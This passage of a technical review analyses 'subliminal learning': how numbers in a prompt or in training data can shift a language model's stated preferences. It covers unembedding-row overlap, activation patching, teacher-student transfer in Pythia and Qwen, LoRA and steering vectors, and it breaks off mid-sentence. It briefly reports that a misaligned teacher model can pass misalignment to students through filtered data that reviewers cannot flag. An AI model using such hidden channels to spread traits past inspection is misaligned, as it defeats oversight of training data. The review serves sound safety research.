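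A higher score doesn't guarantee a higher probability, though. If h starts at (0, 0), where the three tokens are equally likely, the same move along the row for "owl" raises the score of 087 by 1.2. But the probability of 087 drops from 33% to 28%, because the score of "owl" rises more.

### From a crowded matrix to owls and 087

The bottleneck means that some rows must overlap, but not that the rows for "owl" and 087 overlap much. One commenter on Zur and colleagues' LessWrong post pointed out that random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles. The usual measure of overlap is the cosine, the dot product of two vectors scaled to length 1. For random vectors in d dimensions, its size is typically about 1/√d, or 0.02 in Gemma-2-2B. If the rows were random and equal in length, raising the score of "owl" by 10 would change the score of an unrelated token by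 about 0.2, which multiplies or divides its odds by about 1.2. Among a thousand numbers, even the odds of the best match would only about double.

So crowding alone produces weak links. A strong link could come from where training happened to put the rows, or from an association the model learned in its layers without any unusual overlap between the output rows. For example, another commenter traced a possible link between owls and the number 121 to an 1827 book on American birds, in which the snowy owl is on plate 121.

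The bottleneck also doesn't explain the effect of the number prompt by itself, because it links the scores of tokens that compete for the same position, but 087 is in the system message and "owl" is a candidate for a much later position. For the overlap to matter, 087 in the system message has to move the final vector towards the row for 087, as if the model were about to output the number. The score of "owl" would then rise because its row points partly the same way, and the scores of other animals would rise less because their rows overlap less with the row for 087.

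Fabien Roger noted in another comment on the post that Zur and colleagues hadn't tested the geometric step directly. He suggested asking the model to repeat "owl" and checking whether 087 becomes more likely than other numbers at that position. He also suggested comparing the cosines of the rows, and removing the owl direction from the input vector for 087 to see whether the link weakens.

### Does overlap predict which numbers work?

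Velmurugan computed the cosine between each animal's row and each number's row, using the same 18 animals and 1,110 number tokens as in his behavioural test. He then correlated these cosines with the log probability of the animal when the prompt tells the model that it loves the number. If overlap drives the effect, numbers whose rows lie closer to the row for "owl" should make "owl" more likely.

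The average correlation was positive but weak, at 0.188 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.108 in the 70B model, so overlap accounts for roughly 3.5% of the variation between numbers in the smaller model and 1.2% in the larger one. The drop is unlikely to be noise, at least for these animals (95% interval for the change −0.127 to −0.035), and 14 of the 18 animals had a lower correlation at 70B.

Velmurugan also checked whether the correlation depends on using the right animal's row. He subtracted the average correlation obtained with the rows of the other 17 animals, which left 0.155 at 8B and only 0.046 at 70B. So more than half of the 70B correlation would also appear if one used the row for "shark" or "koala" to predict the effect on "owl". Presumably some numbers have rows slightly closer to animal words in general.

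Chauhan had reported an even weaker relationship in his blog post. Across 56 pairs of animals and numbers in the 1B model, the size of the effect correlated with the cosine at 0.069 and with the plain dot product at 0.020. This is not strong evidence against the geometric explanation, because a correlation of 0.069 across 56 pairs is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.20 to 0.33, and because he measured the effect with the ratio that depends so heavily on an animal's baseline probability. Still, it directly tested the geometry in the model that he and Shah later used to argue that post-training activates it, and they omit the result from their paper. They instead conclude that the geometric mechanism "is largely real", apparently because most animals still gain probability when one measures the absolute lift. But a positive lift only shows that the prompts change the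 model's answers, not that overlapping rows are the reason.

A low correlation doesn't prove that overlap is irrelevant, because the cosine doesn't account for the length of the rows, and overlap might matter only for the few numbers where it is largest. But if static geometry were the main reason some numbers work better than others, it should predict far more than 1% to 4% of the variation.

### Similarity, readability and control

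The cosine between two rows depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every prompt. To find out what happens while the model runs, one can test whether the animal is already readable at an intermediate layer and whether the state at that layer controls the answer.

The logit lens tests readability by applying the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer as if that layer were the last, which gives every token a provisional score. The LessWrong author who questioned how Zur and colleagues choose their numbers tried this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For each of ten animals, the author took the five numbers that gained most when the prompt says the model loves the animal, and traced how much the prompt changed the scores of the animal and its numbers from layer to layer. The animals' scores rose through the network, with an average slope of 0.18 (standard deviation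 0.08), while the numbers' scores stayed nearly flat, at 0.03 (standard deviation 0.04). The author took this as a sign that the numbers aren't entangled with the animals, since otherwise their scores should rise together.

The flat lines count against a strong overlap but are compatible with a weak one. In the toy example, 087 gains 0.6 for every 1 that "owl" gains because the cosine of their rows is 0.6. With a cosine of 0.17, a number would rise at about a sixth of the animal's rate, which is what the author measured.

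The author also chose the numbers from data published by Zur and colleagues, assuming that numbers which work in an 8B model would work in the 1B model. This may have been a mistake. In the published data, the numbers for peacocks gained around 9, and a steady climb of that size over the 1B model's 16 layers would need a slope above 0.5. The measured slopes vary too little to include several such cases, so the published data may well come from a model other than the 1B.

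Velmurugan measured readability more systematically, going from number to animal as the number prompt does. At each layer, he used the animal's row to compute a provisional score at the last token before the answer, and checked how well that score predicted each number's final effect. The prediction improved late in both models, reaching half its final strength 72% of the way through the 8B model and 74% of the way through the 70B model. At the number's position in the system message, the animal was barely readable at any layer. So the model doesn't seem to turn 087 into something resembling "owl" as soon as it reads the number.

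To test control, Velmurugan patched the residual-stream vector at the last token from a run with one number (the donor) into a run with another (the recipient). He used 256 three-digit numbers in 128 pairs, swapped in both directions. For each animal, he then fitted

$$z_{\mathrm{patched}}=\alpha+\beta\, z_{\mathrm{donor}}+\gamma\, z_{\mathrm{recipient}}+\epsilon$$

where z is the animal's score minus the average score of the other animals. If the answer follows the donor's number, β is near 1 and γ near 0. If the swap changes nothing, it is the other way round. The average values of β were:

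| Share of layers completed | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| about 25% | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| about 50% | 0.038 | 0.773 |
| about 75% | 0.592 | 0.938 |
| about 90% | 0.780 | 0.948 |
| about 97% | 0.974 | 0.984 |

Halfway through the 8B model, the last token's vector contains almost none of the information that determines which number's effect will appear, while at the same point in the 70B model it contains most of it. The difference remains when layers are counted from the end. With eight layers left, β was 0.592 at 8B and 0.948 at 70B. When Velmurugan paired the answers with the wrong donors, the coefficients were close to zero. His original estimator had failed this check because its two sides shared a term, as in the ratio regressions, and he replaced it before collecting the data for the comparison.

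The high values near the end are expected, because the last vector determines the output completely. A high β is also compatible with a tiny number effect, because the coefficients measure where the number's influence arrives, not how large it is. In the middle of the 70B model, the vector already controls most of the answer, but the answer can't yet be read from it well using the animal's row. The information about the number must therefore be in some other form, which later layers convert into a score for the animal. Overlap between output rows can't perform that conversion, because it only matters once the vector reaches the output matrix.

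Velmurugan points out that in the larger model, row similarity predicts behaviour less well while patching takes effect earlier. He thinks these two trends should go together if row similarity were the whole explanation. It isn't obvious why they should, because a number's influence could arrive early and still pass through the overlap between rows at the last step. He is more convincing when he says that his experiments don't identify the responsible mechanism. They also can't show what post-training contributed, because all the models he tested were instruct models.

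The two Qwen3 models in which he found no positive link create another difficulty for the geometric account. They split numbers into digits, so they have no row for 087 that could overlap with the row for "owl". Scoring only the first digit didn't show a positive link either, with correlations of 0.024 and 0.021. If Qwen-2.5 also splits numbers, it has no single row for 23 that could overlap with the row for "cat", the pair that is Zur and colleagues' most impressive example.

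### What happens when someone edits the rows

Changing the geometry is the most direct way to test its role. Madl (2026) did this in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, for traits that pass from a teacher to a student during training. He trained a teacher to favour one token, such as "seven" or "owl", and then trained a student to match the teacher's probabilities for all tokens except the favoured one, which he left out of the loss. The student still picked up the preference. In Pythia-410M, a small base model, the probability of the omitted token rose from about 0.00007 to about 0.5.

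Madl then removed from the token's row everything it shared with its closest neighbours in the matrix, and the probability fell below 0.001. Removing a random part of the same dimension had no effect. Because removing the shared part also weakens the row, he ran another test without editing it. He trained a student on the base model's own probabilities with some extra probability on the neighbours, and the missing token's probability rose to as much as 0.13. Putting the extra probability on random tokens of similar frequency had no effect.

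So overlapping rows can change which token a model prefers. But the neighbours in these experiments are mostly related words, so the results don't require an animal's row to overlap with a number's. The neighbours of "seven" were "eight", "nine" and "six", and those of "owl" included "eagle". Madl also trained students on number sequences, but there the hidden preference was for a particular digit, and 36 of its 40 closest neighbours were other number tokens. The preference still passed through the overlap, but the digit's probability only reached 0.017.

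Evidence from other training experiments is mixed. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* reports that traits can transfer without global token entanglement, whereas *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* finds that entanglement geometry predicts which answer letters transfer most strongly in Qwen2.5-7B.

Madl's edit would be easy to adapt to the number prompt. One could remove from the row for "owl" whatever it shares with the row for 087, run the prompt again, and compare the result with that of a random edit. If the prompt still made "owl" more likely, the effect would not require the overlap. No published study seems to have tried this in either an instruct model or its base.

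### Does post-training change the matrix?

Chauhan and Shah's claim also assumes that the geometry existed before post-training. The correlation of 0.979 between the two Llama matrices means that a typical row could have changed by about a fifth of its length, but if the changes are unsystematic, the overlaps between pairs of rows would still correlate at about 0.96 across the two models. The rows for animals and numbers, which Chauhan and Shah don't report separately, could have changed more than the average row, but it seems unlikely that post-training created the overlaps from nothing.

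Miyashita compared the matrices of two other pairs using singular value decomposition, which breaks each matrix into a ranked list of directions that each assign every token a weight. When the final vector moves along a direction, the scores of the tokens with the highest weights rise the most. For each of the first 30 directions, Miyashita listed the top 20 tokens and computed the average cosine between their rows.

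In Gemma-2-2B, the base and instruct models had the same top tokens, and their average cosines differed by less than 0.003. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the top tokens for several directions changed from punctuation and brackets in the base model to Turkish, Korean and English words in the instruct model. For one of these directions, the average cosine fell from 0.33 to 0.23. Miyashita concludes that post-training restructured Qwen's matrix but not Gemma's.

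The Qwen result may be partly an artefact of the method. A direction and its opposite are equally valid outputs of the decomposition, and Miyashita's published code lists only the tokens with the largest positive weights. If the sign flips between the two models, the code will list tokens from the other end of the same direction, even if the matrix has barely changed. Qwen's directions after the first are also similar in strength, so a small change in the weights can mix them. Comparing the matrices row by row would avoid both problems.

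An unchanged matrix can still affect what post-training does. Madl compared OLMo 2 1B Instruct with its base model on neutral prompts and found that "always" had gained the most, along with hedges such as "often" and "typically". When he removed the overlap between each word's row and its neighbours, almost all of the gain disappeared, while a random edit didn't reduce it. The calculation was too unstable at 7B to confirm this. The result suggests that post-training moves the final vector along directions that similar words share. This evidence is weaker than his training experiments, because the edit removes much of what distinguishes "always" from an unrelated word and so would shrink almost any gain in that word.

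### How much the overlap can carry

Zur and colleagues' cat example gives a rough idea of how much overlap the strongest effects would need. For "cat" to go from 1% to 90%, its score has to rise by about 6.8 relative to everything else. Suppose there is a row for 23, all rows are equally long, and the prompt only moves the final vector along the row for 23. With a cosine of 0.1, the score of "23" would have to rise by 68 to lift "cat" by 6.8, and the model would almost certainly answer "23". With a cosine of 0.5, "23" would rise by about 14, and "cat" could still reach 90% if "23" had started out at least 8,000 times less likely than "cat". That is possible, but 0.5 would be a remarkably high cosine for an animal and a number. In GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, Miyashita found a direction whose top 20 tokens were all numbers, and even their rows had an average cosine of only 0.28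 with one another.

So the large effects probably depend on the layers before the matrix, which would have to move the final vector towards "cat" itself. Static overlap may explain a little of the variation between numbers, perhaps a few percent in the 8B model and less in the 70B model.

The geometry of the output vocabulary can explain even less of the gap between base and instruct models. If the unembedding matrix is nearly the same in both, the gap has to come from the vectors that reach it or from how the experimenters prompted the base model. Post-training might make the number prompt move the final vector further, while the existing overlaps still determine which animal becomes more likely. This would be a reasonable version of Chauhan and Shah's claim, but the overlaps should then predict well which numbers work in an instruct model, and in Velmurugan's data they do not.

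## Traits passed on through unrelated training data

Numbers in a model's training data, like numbers in its prompt, can change its favourite animal. Researchers have studied the training effect more closely than the prompt effect and have tested it in base models.

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model that it loves owls and had it continue lists of numbers, producing text such as "(285, 574, 384, …)". They filtered out every completion that didn't fit a strict format, so only numbers remained. They then trained a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on these lists. The student had never been told that it loved owls, but after training it named owls as its favourite animal far more often than before. For comparison, they trained control students on numbers that the same model generated without the instruction.

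The work, published in *Nature* in 2026, reports the same effect for other animals and for trees, and for teachers that wrote code or mathematical reasoning instead of numbers. A misaligned teacher could also pass on its misalignment, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The researchers could not reliably detect the traits by reading the data themselves or by asking a language model to look for them.

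van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment on three instruct models and found that the size of the effect varies enormously. A control student made from Qwen2.5 7B named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 0.06% of its answers, and a student trained on numbers from a Trump-loving teacher did so in about 78%. But the same model became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that loved them. Gemma 3 4B showed a weaker effect than Qwen, and Ministral 8B almost none. The researchers suspect that differences in post-training could be one reason, but they didn't test this. In any case, post-training alone doesn't guarantee that a model will pick up hidden traits.

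Cloud and colleagues write that the effect only occurs when teacher and student share a "base model", meaning the model that both started from. In their language experiments, this was already an instruct model. A teacher made from GPT-4.1 nano passed its preference to a student made from GPT-4.1 nano, but not to one made from Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could pass preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

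### Why imitation pulls a student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this. If a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, one sufficiently small step of gradient descent on the teacher's outputs moves it towards the teacher, whatever the inputs are.

A first-order approximation is enough to see why. Suppose the teacher's own training changed the shared starting weights by a small amount Δ_T. Let J be the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each weight, measured at the starting weights. On a given input, the teacher's outputs now differ from the original outputs by about JΔ_T. The student still produces the original outputs, so this difference is its error. A gradient step with learning rate η on half the squared error changes the student's weights by

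$$\Delta_S=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T$$

and the overlap between the two changes is

$$\Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S=\eta\,\Delta_T^{\top}J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\;\ge\;0$$

A squared length can't be negative. The overlap is an average of squared lengths when there are many inputs, and a weighted squared length with the usual loss for language models, so it can't be negative in those cases either.

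If the teacher's change, Δ_T, came from a gradient step on a loss that falls when the model names owls, then a student step that overlaps positively with Δ_T also lowers that loss, to first order. The student becomes more likely to name owls even though it trained only on numbers, because some of the weights that changed the teacher's numbers also changed its answers about animals.

The theorem guarantees only the sign of the overlap. The overlap could be tiny, and it is zero if the teacher's training didn't change its outputs on these inputs. If the student starts from different weights, its matrix J differs from the teacher's and the overlap is no longer a square, so transfer isn't guaranteed, though it may still happen. The owl teacher also doesn't quite fit the theorem, because it was given an instruction and its weights didn't change.

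The argument does not depend on post-training, so it applies equally to instruct models, base models and networks unrelated to language.

### Digits learned from noise

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the last case with a small network that learned to classify handwritten digits without training on any digits. Chauhan and Shah then used this experiment to find out where in the network the transfer happens.

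Their network has two hidden layers of 512 units each and 13 outputs. Ten outputs stand for the digits, and the other three have no meaning. The teacher trains on images of digits, with a loss on only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same random weights and learns to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of pure noise. It then classifies 54.3% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, even though its training never used the ten digit outputs.

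The softmax bottleneck can't be responsible here, because 13 rows fit easily into 512 dimensions. A hidden trait can therefore pass between models even when the output vocabulary is too small to cause this bottleneck.

Chauhan and Shah also varied the teacher's learning rate, which affects how far its weights move from the shared starting point:

| Teacher's learning rate | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
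|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 91.9% | 56.8% |
| 0.0003 | 94.3% | 54.3% |
| 0.001 | 96.2% | 49.9% |
| 0.003 | 96.6% | 27.5% |
| 0.01 | 94.8% | 10.4% |

At a learning rate of 0.01, the teacher is still an excellent classifier, but the student performs no better than chance. This isn't surprising, because the theorem guarantees nothing for large changes to the teacher. More surprisingly, transfer works best at a learning rate of 0.0001, even though training at that rate changes the teacher's first layer by 41% of its original size.

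Chauhan and Shah argue that the student fails because its internal coordinates no longer match the teacher's, not because the teacher's outputs contain less information. The teacher's three meaningless outputs carried about 1.84 bits of information about the digit when transfer worked and 1.79 bits when it failed. But Chauhan and Shah must have measured this on images of digits, while the student is trained only on the teacher's responses to noise. Those responses could have become less useful without affecting the measurement.

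Freezing individual layers gives clearer evidence. In this experiment, the student reached 42.3% accuracy when all its layers could change, 38.2% when Chauhan and Shah froze its output layer, and only 15.2% when they froze its first layer. So nearly all the necessary learning happens before the output layer. But the student still has to start with the same output layer as the teacher. When Chauhan and Shah randomised that layer again, accuracy fell from 64.3% to 9.3%.

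The student's accuracy under supposedly identical default conditions is 54.3% in one experiment, 42.3% in another and 64.3% in a third. Chauhan and Shah attribute this to different random seeds, which seems unlikely because the reported spread between seeds within each experiment is only 1.4 to 5.8 percentage points. Some other setting probably differed too. The effect of freezing the first layer is too large for this discrepancy to explain, but comparisons between the experiments are unreliable.

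### The same experiment without instruction tuning

Chauhan and Shah's networks show that hidden transfer doesn't require alignment training, but digit classifiers are very different from language models. Tang and colleagues closed most of this gap by adapting the owl experiment for base models.

Each teacher was a copy of Pythia-160M trained on 50 sentence openings such as "My favorite animal is the", all completed with the same animal. The teacher then continued prompts made of a phrase such as "Here is a number sequence:" and 10 to 20 random three-digit numbers. For each teacher, a student that started as a fresh copy of Pythia trained on 10,000 well-formed lists collected from 100,000 of these prompts. The lists were plain text, without chat markers. The student's score was the average probability it gave the teacher's animal after 50 new sentence openings, minus the same average for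 a control student trained on numbers from the unmodified model.

The students acquired the teacher's preference. Averaged over four versions of the model, the probability of the teacher's preferred animal rose by 29 to 47 percentage points, depending on the animal, while the combined probability of nine other animals fell by one or two points. The increase was only 1.8 points after openings where an animal would make no sense, such as "The capital of France is".

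Pythia suits this test because its training text, the Pile, dates from 2020 and so is very unlikely to contain the instruction data that complicates tests of newer base models.

Tang and colleagues then tested how similar the teacher and student need to be. They used Pythia variants that differed in their starting weights or in the order of their training text, and OLMo models trained on different collections of text. The table's middle column gives the share of students that scored above every control student. If training on the teacher's numbers had no effect, this share would usually stay below about 6%.

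| What teacher and student share | Students above all controls | Median gain among those students (points) |
|---|---|---|
| **Pythia:** everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| **OLMo:** everything | 86% | 9.6 |
| Starting weights, but not training text | 37% | 2.1 |
| Training text, but not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 |
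| Neither | 37% | 2.5 |
| **Different sizes** (Pythia 160M and 410M) | 18% | 1.9 |
| **Different architectures** (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer is strongest between copies of the same model, but none of these shared properties is necessary. This contradicts Cloud and colleagues' claim that transfer always requires a shared starting model, but not their theorem, which describes a case where transfer must happen and doesn't rule out others. The cross-model effects are also mostly small. Among the students that beat every control, the median gain was 0.8 points, which would be easy to miss in a handful of runs, although the best student in that row gained 61 points.

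Tang and colleagues trained two new Pythia variants for the rows on starting weights. They had found that the released variants, which were supposed to have different starting weights, had the same ones as the original model, since their weights after the first training step match the original's exactly.

It isn't clear why transfer works between models with different starting weights. All these models are trained on large amounts of English text and divide it into tokens in similar ways, so they may learn some of the same associations between numbers and animals. In that case, a teacher's numbers would carry a weak signal that many models can learn from, along with a stronger one that only copies of the teacher can.

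Tang and colleagues tried a second training method, in which the student writes its own text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. With this method, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But the preference is less hidden here, because the teacher's probabilities include one for "bear" even where the text doesn't mention bears. When they used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens and removed animal names from the comparison, transfer dropped sharply, and almost none remained from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. The experiments with number lists are better evidence that traits can pass through data without a reader noticing.

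### Teaching and learning develop separately

Pythia's developers released checkpoints from throughout its pretraining, so Tang and colleagues could see when the effect appears. When teacher and student came from the same checkpoint, transfer was weak for much of pretraining and then rose sharply, at a time that varied between versions of the model. The early teachers had learned the preference and named the right animal almost perfectly, but their numbers had little effect on their students.

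To find out whether the teacher or the student was responsible, Tang and colleagues combined every teacher checkpoint with every student checkpoint from step 75,000 to the end at step 143,000. The results fit a simple product:

$$\text{transfer}_{ij}\approx a_i\,b_j$$

where a_i measures how well checkpoint i teaches and b_j how well checkpoint j learns. With a correction for how close together the two checkpoints are, this product explained 95–98% of the variation in thirteen such grids, and 90–97% when predicting results that the researchers had left out of the fit. The two abilities can diverge. For example, Pythia-160M at step 85,000 was better as a teacher than as a student. Its numbers had a larger effect on later checkpoints than on copies of itself.

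The separation was even clearer with the second training method. In all 33 grids, a teacher made from the checkpoint at step 2,000 could pass a preference to much later students, but later teachers passed almost nothing to a student at step 2,000.

Both abilities therefore develop while the model is only learning to predict text. Because they are separate, they also complicate any comparison between base and instruct models. If an instruct model passes a trait to its own copy more strongly than its base model does, post-training may have made it a better teacher, a better student, or both. Training the base model on the instruct model's numbers, and the instruct model on the base model's, could show which, but none of these studies reports doing so.

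### How much the frequency of numbers explains

A teacher's preference could lie in the order of its numbers, in how they depend on the prompt, or in how often it writes each number. To test the last possibility, Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a teacher's completions. They then replaced every number in lists from the unmodified model with a random draw from these counts. The new lists had roughly the teacher's number frequencies but no other trace of the teacher.

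They measured how much transfer remained as

$$\frac{p_{\mathrm{frequency}}-p_{\mathrm{control}}}{p_{\mathrm{teacher}}-p_{\mathrm{control}}}$$

where each p is the probability of the animal after training on that kind of list. For dogs in Pythia-160M, the probability was 0.730 with the teacher's own lists, 0.459 with the frequency-only lists and 0.011 for the control, so 62% of the transfer remained. Across four animals and three versions of Pythia the figure ranged from 40% to 92%.

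Transfer also depends on which numbers are frequent. When Tang and colleagues kept the shape of the frequency distribution but reassigned the frequencies to other numbers of the same length, transfer fell to about the control level in five of six comparisons. Pythia must therefore have some link between particular numbers and particular animals, at least when it trains on those numbers.

Earlier work on instruct models found almost the opposite. Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across a teacher's responses in GPT-4.1 nano, and *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* did the same with Qwen and Gemma. Shuffling preserves how often each number appears, but it removed most of the transfer. van der Weijden and colleagues likewise found that a simple classifier could barely distinguish numbers generated by a Qwen model with a preference for pandas from those of a control, scoring 0.53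 where chance is 0.5.

Details of the experiment make it doubtful that post-training moves the hidden signal from the frequency of numbers into their order. Tang and colleagues trained their teachers to stop after naming an animal, and the teachers then tended to stop early when writing numbers too. In the main frequency experiment, their completions contained only 1.0 to 1.2 numbers on average. A list with one number has no order to lose, so frequencies naturally preserve much of the signal. Among twelve teachers that wrote longer lists, only 11% of the transfer remained at the end of pretraining, which is much closer to the results for instruct models.

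List length isn't the whole explanation. When the same twelve training recipes were applied to the checkpoint at step 125,000, where the lists were somewhat longer, 54% of the transfer remained. In OLMo, the strongest teachers also wrote mostly one number at a time, but only 5–36% of the transfer remained. OLMo is also a base model here, so the role of frequencies varies a good deal even without post-training. The difference between Pythia and the instruct models can't be attributed to post-training, because it could also be due to size, training data or how the researchers created the teachers.

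### What carries the trait

*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* attributes transfer to a small set of tokens in the teacher's lists, which it calls divergence tokens. These occur at the roughly 5–18% of positions where teachers with different favourite animals would write different next tokens. Students trained only on divergence tokens still acquired the preference, while students trained on all the other tokens mostly did not. Training a single early layer was enough to transfer the preference. Slightly rewording the prompts mostly suppressed the transfer, and so did mixing data from Qwen and Gemma teachers with the same preference.

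If this account is right, any model whose preference changes some of its numbers will produce divergence tokens, whether or not it has been post-trained. Post-training could still change how many there are, for example by making a model more certain about its next token. The account identifies which tokens matter but doesn't answer the main question, which is why learning them should make a student prefer cats.

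Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation for that step. They measured how "You love cats" changes the teacher's residual stream on average while it writes numbers, and compared this with the average difference between a trained student and the original model. The two directions became closely aligned during training. Adding the student's direction to the original model made it prefer cats, and undoing the change along that direction in the student removed more than half of the effect. When they removed the teacher's direction while the teacher wrote numbers, students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the preference.

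The argument behind the theorem also applies to the residual stream. Adding a small vector v changes the teacher's outputs by about Kv, where K is the matrix of rates at which the outputs change with the residual stream. The student's error pushes its residual stream in the direction KᵀKv, whose overlap with v is ‖Kv‖², which can't be negative. Blank and colleagues found a small but consistent component of this kind in the training signal from cat-loving teachers. This also helps extend the argument to the owl teacher, whose weights never changed, as long as its instruction works roughly like adding a vector.

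On this account, a trait passes on if the model has a direction for it that affects its behaviour. Blank and colleagues found support for this in tests of 16 animals in Qwen. When an animal's direction didn't change the original model's preferences, as with raccoons and giraffes, the preference for that animal didn't transfer either. A base model could have such directions too, so transfer wouldn't require post-training. But post-training might make some directions more effective, so a trait that doesn't transfer in the base model could transfer in the instruct model. The experiments can't show whether this happens because all the models were post-trained.

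Tang and colleagues ran a related test in Pythia with 102 teachers that preferred dogs. Teachers whose direction had a stronger effect on the original model also passed on their preference more strongly, with a rank correlation of 0.80. But the relationship disappeared once Tang and colleagues adjusted for how strongly each teacher preferred dogs. This is weaker evidence against Blank and colleagues than it may seem, because a teacher with a stronger preference should also have a stronger direction, so adjusting for the preference removes much of what the direction could explain. More than half of the teachers were also close to the maximum on both measures, which leaves little variation to compare.

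Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give post-training a larger role, though mostly by implication. LoRA is a cheap training method that leaves a model's original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and learns a small correction:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank r limits how complex the correction BA can be, and α scales the correction. Nief and colleagues found that transfer is strongest at intermediate ranks and disappears when all the weights can change. In Qwen, transfer peaked at rank 8 for cats and at rank 64 for eagles, owls and wolves.

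They also found that the effect depends heavily on the chat format. Students trained with Qwen's default system message, which tells the model it is Qwen, chose wolves in up to 50.4% of their answers when the same message was present. With an empty system message, the same students chose wolves in only 12.9%. The original model's rate was 8.9%. Applying the correction only at the word "Qwen" in the system message preserved most of the effect for cats and eagles. For students trained with an empty system message, applying it only at the chat markers had the same result. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues removed the chat format from both training and testing.

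The Pythia results show that base models are also vulnerable, even though the chat format comes from post-training. Tang and colleagues used no chat markers, and their training and test prompts had little in common beyond ordinary words. Context mattered in Pythia too, since removing the example numbers from the student's training prompts roughly halved the transfer, but at least 95 of the 102 teachers still had a positive effect. One plausible explanation for both studies' results is that post-training gives a model a few tokens that appear in every conversation, and a hidden trait becomes tied to those tokens where possible. Post-training would then affect where the trait is located, but would not cause the transfer itself.

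Tang and colleagues also found that transfer can happen without LoRA. When they trained all of Pythia's weights, the common optimiser AdamW produced no transfer at any of eight learning rates, as Nief and colleagues would predict, but plain gradient descent did produce it. This also contradicts Blank and colleagues, who concluded that the effect needs an optimiser like Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. Blank and colleagues may not have tried high enough learning rates, since plain gradient descent needed one several hundred times higher than AdamW did with LoRA. However, they report that they couldn't reproduce another group's success with plain gradient descent.

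In the experiments that compared optimisers, the students that acquired the preference became worse at predicting ordinary text by roughly 1 to 4 nats per token, so their perplexity (roughly, the number of tokens a model is choosing between) rose at least 2.7-fold. The result refutes the claim that LoRA is necessary, but a developer would be unlikely to release such a model, so full training may still rarely pass on traits in practice.

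### From training back to prompting

The Pythia results show that links between numbers and animals can affect a language model without alignment training. Chauhan and Shah advise auditors to examine the instruct model, but if text written by other models can carry traits, a hidden preference could already enter during pretraining. It is unclear whether that preference would survive among trillions of tokens from other sources, since the students in these experiments trained almost entirely on model-written text.

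However, the results don't show that a base model has the number effect. Training on a number and mentioning it in a prompt test two different properties of a model. Suppose a model with weights θ takes a small training step, with learning rate η, that makes the number n more likely in some context c. The probability of the animal a after a question q then changes by about

$$\Delta\log P(a\mid q)\approx\eta\;\nabla_\theta\log P(a\mid q)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log P(n\mid c)$$

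This is large if the same weights influence both the number and the animal. A prompt leaves the weights alone, and its effect is

$$\log P(a\mid n,q)-\log P(a\mid q)$$

This depends on what the model already does with a number it reads. A base model could have a strong link of the first kind and none of the second. Post-training might then create the second kind, for instance by training the model so that a statement about what it loves influences its later answers. Chauhan and Shah's claim about alignment training could still be right in this narrower form.

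Their base model was also larger than Pythia-160M, and Tang and colleagues picked animals that Pythia already named fairly often. Because Tang and colleagues didn't compare Pythia with an instruct model made from it, their experiments can't show whether post-training makes transfer stronger or weaker.

Pythia would nevertheless be a convenient model in which to look for the number effect. Tang and colleagues already know which numbers a dog-loving teacher writes unusually often, and that training on them makes Pythia prefer dogs. One could put those numbers before "My favorite animal is the" in the unmodified model and check whether they make "dog" more likely than other numbers do. If so, the number effect exists without post-training. If not, Pythia has a link between the numbers and dogs that has an effect through training but not through a prompt, and Chauhan and Shah's single positive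 animal out of 20 would seem less likely to come from a flaw in their test.

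## Directions for analogy and moral framing that are present before tuning and used after it

Pythia's link between numbers and dogs may have no effect until someone trains the model on those numbers. Researchers have reported something similar for more ordinary concepts, such as explaining by analogy or describing an act sympathetically. They can find traces of these concepts in a base model, but the concepts seem to influence the model's answers only after post-training.

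This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, an older and more general claim that Zhou and colleagues proposed in their 2023 paper on a model called LIMA. The hypothesis is that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment mostly teaches it which style and format to use. The paper's main evidence was that fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples produced answers that, in Xu's summary, matched the quality of GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Xu also cites a 2025 test by Venhoff and colleagues, in which steering base models with suitable vectors recovered 91% of the performance of models trained to reason.

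Alignment training could create vulnerabilities even if the hypothesis is true, because the hypothesis is about a model's capabilities and a vulnerability depends on how the model behaves. If post-training only has to connect existing structure to the output, a small amount of it could be enough to open a hidden channel.

### Steering towards analogies

Xu's study of analogies is the broadest attempt to track how this connection forms. He took 1,000 concepts, such as how bar codes work, from questions on Reddit. He used 600 to extract the direction that separates requests for an analogy from requests for a technical explanation, 100 to choose the steering layer, and 300 for the final test of the instruct models. The seven matched pairs of base and instruct models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and had 2 to 32 billion parameters.

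The raw direction overlapped with the unembedding row for "Imagine", a word that begins many analogies, and strong steering made Gemma repeat "imagine" 37 to 40 times in a response. After Xu subtracted the overlap, the word appeared 3 to 6 times at the same steering strength.

A larger model, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, scored each response from 1 to 5 for the quality of its analogy (A), its fluency (F) and how well it addressed the question (I). Xu combined the scores with a harmonic mean,

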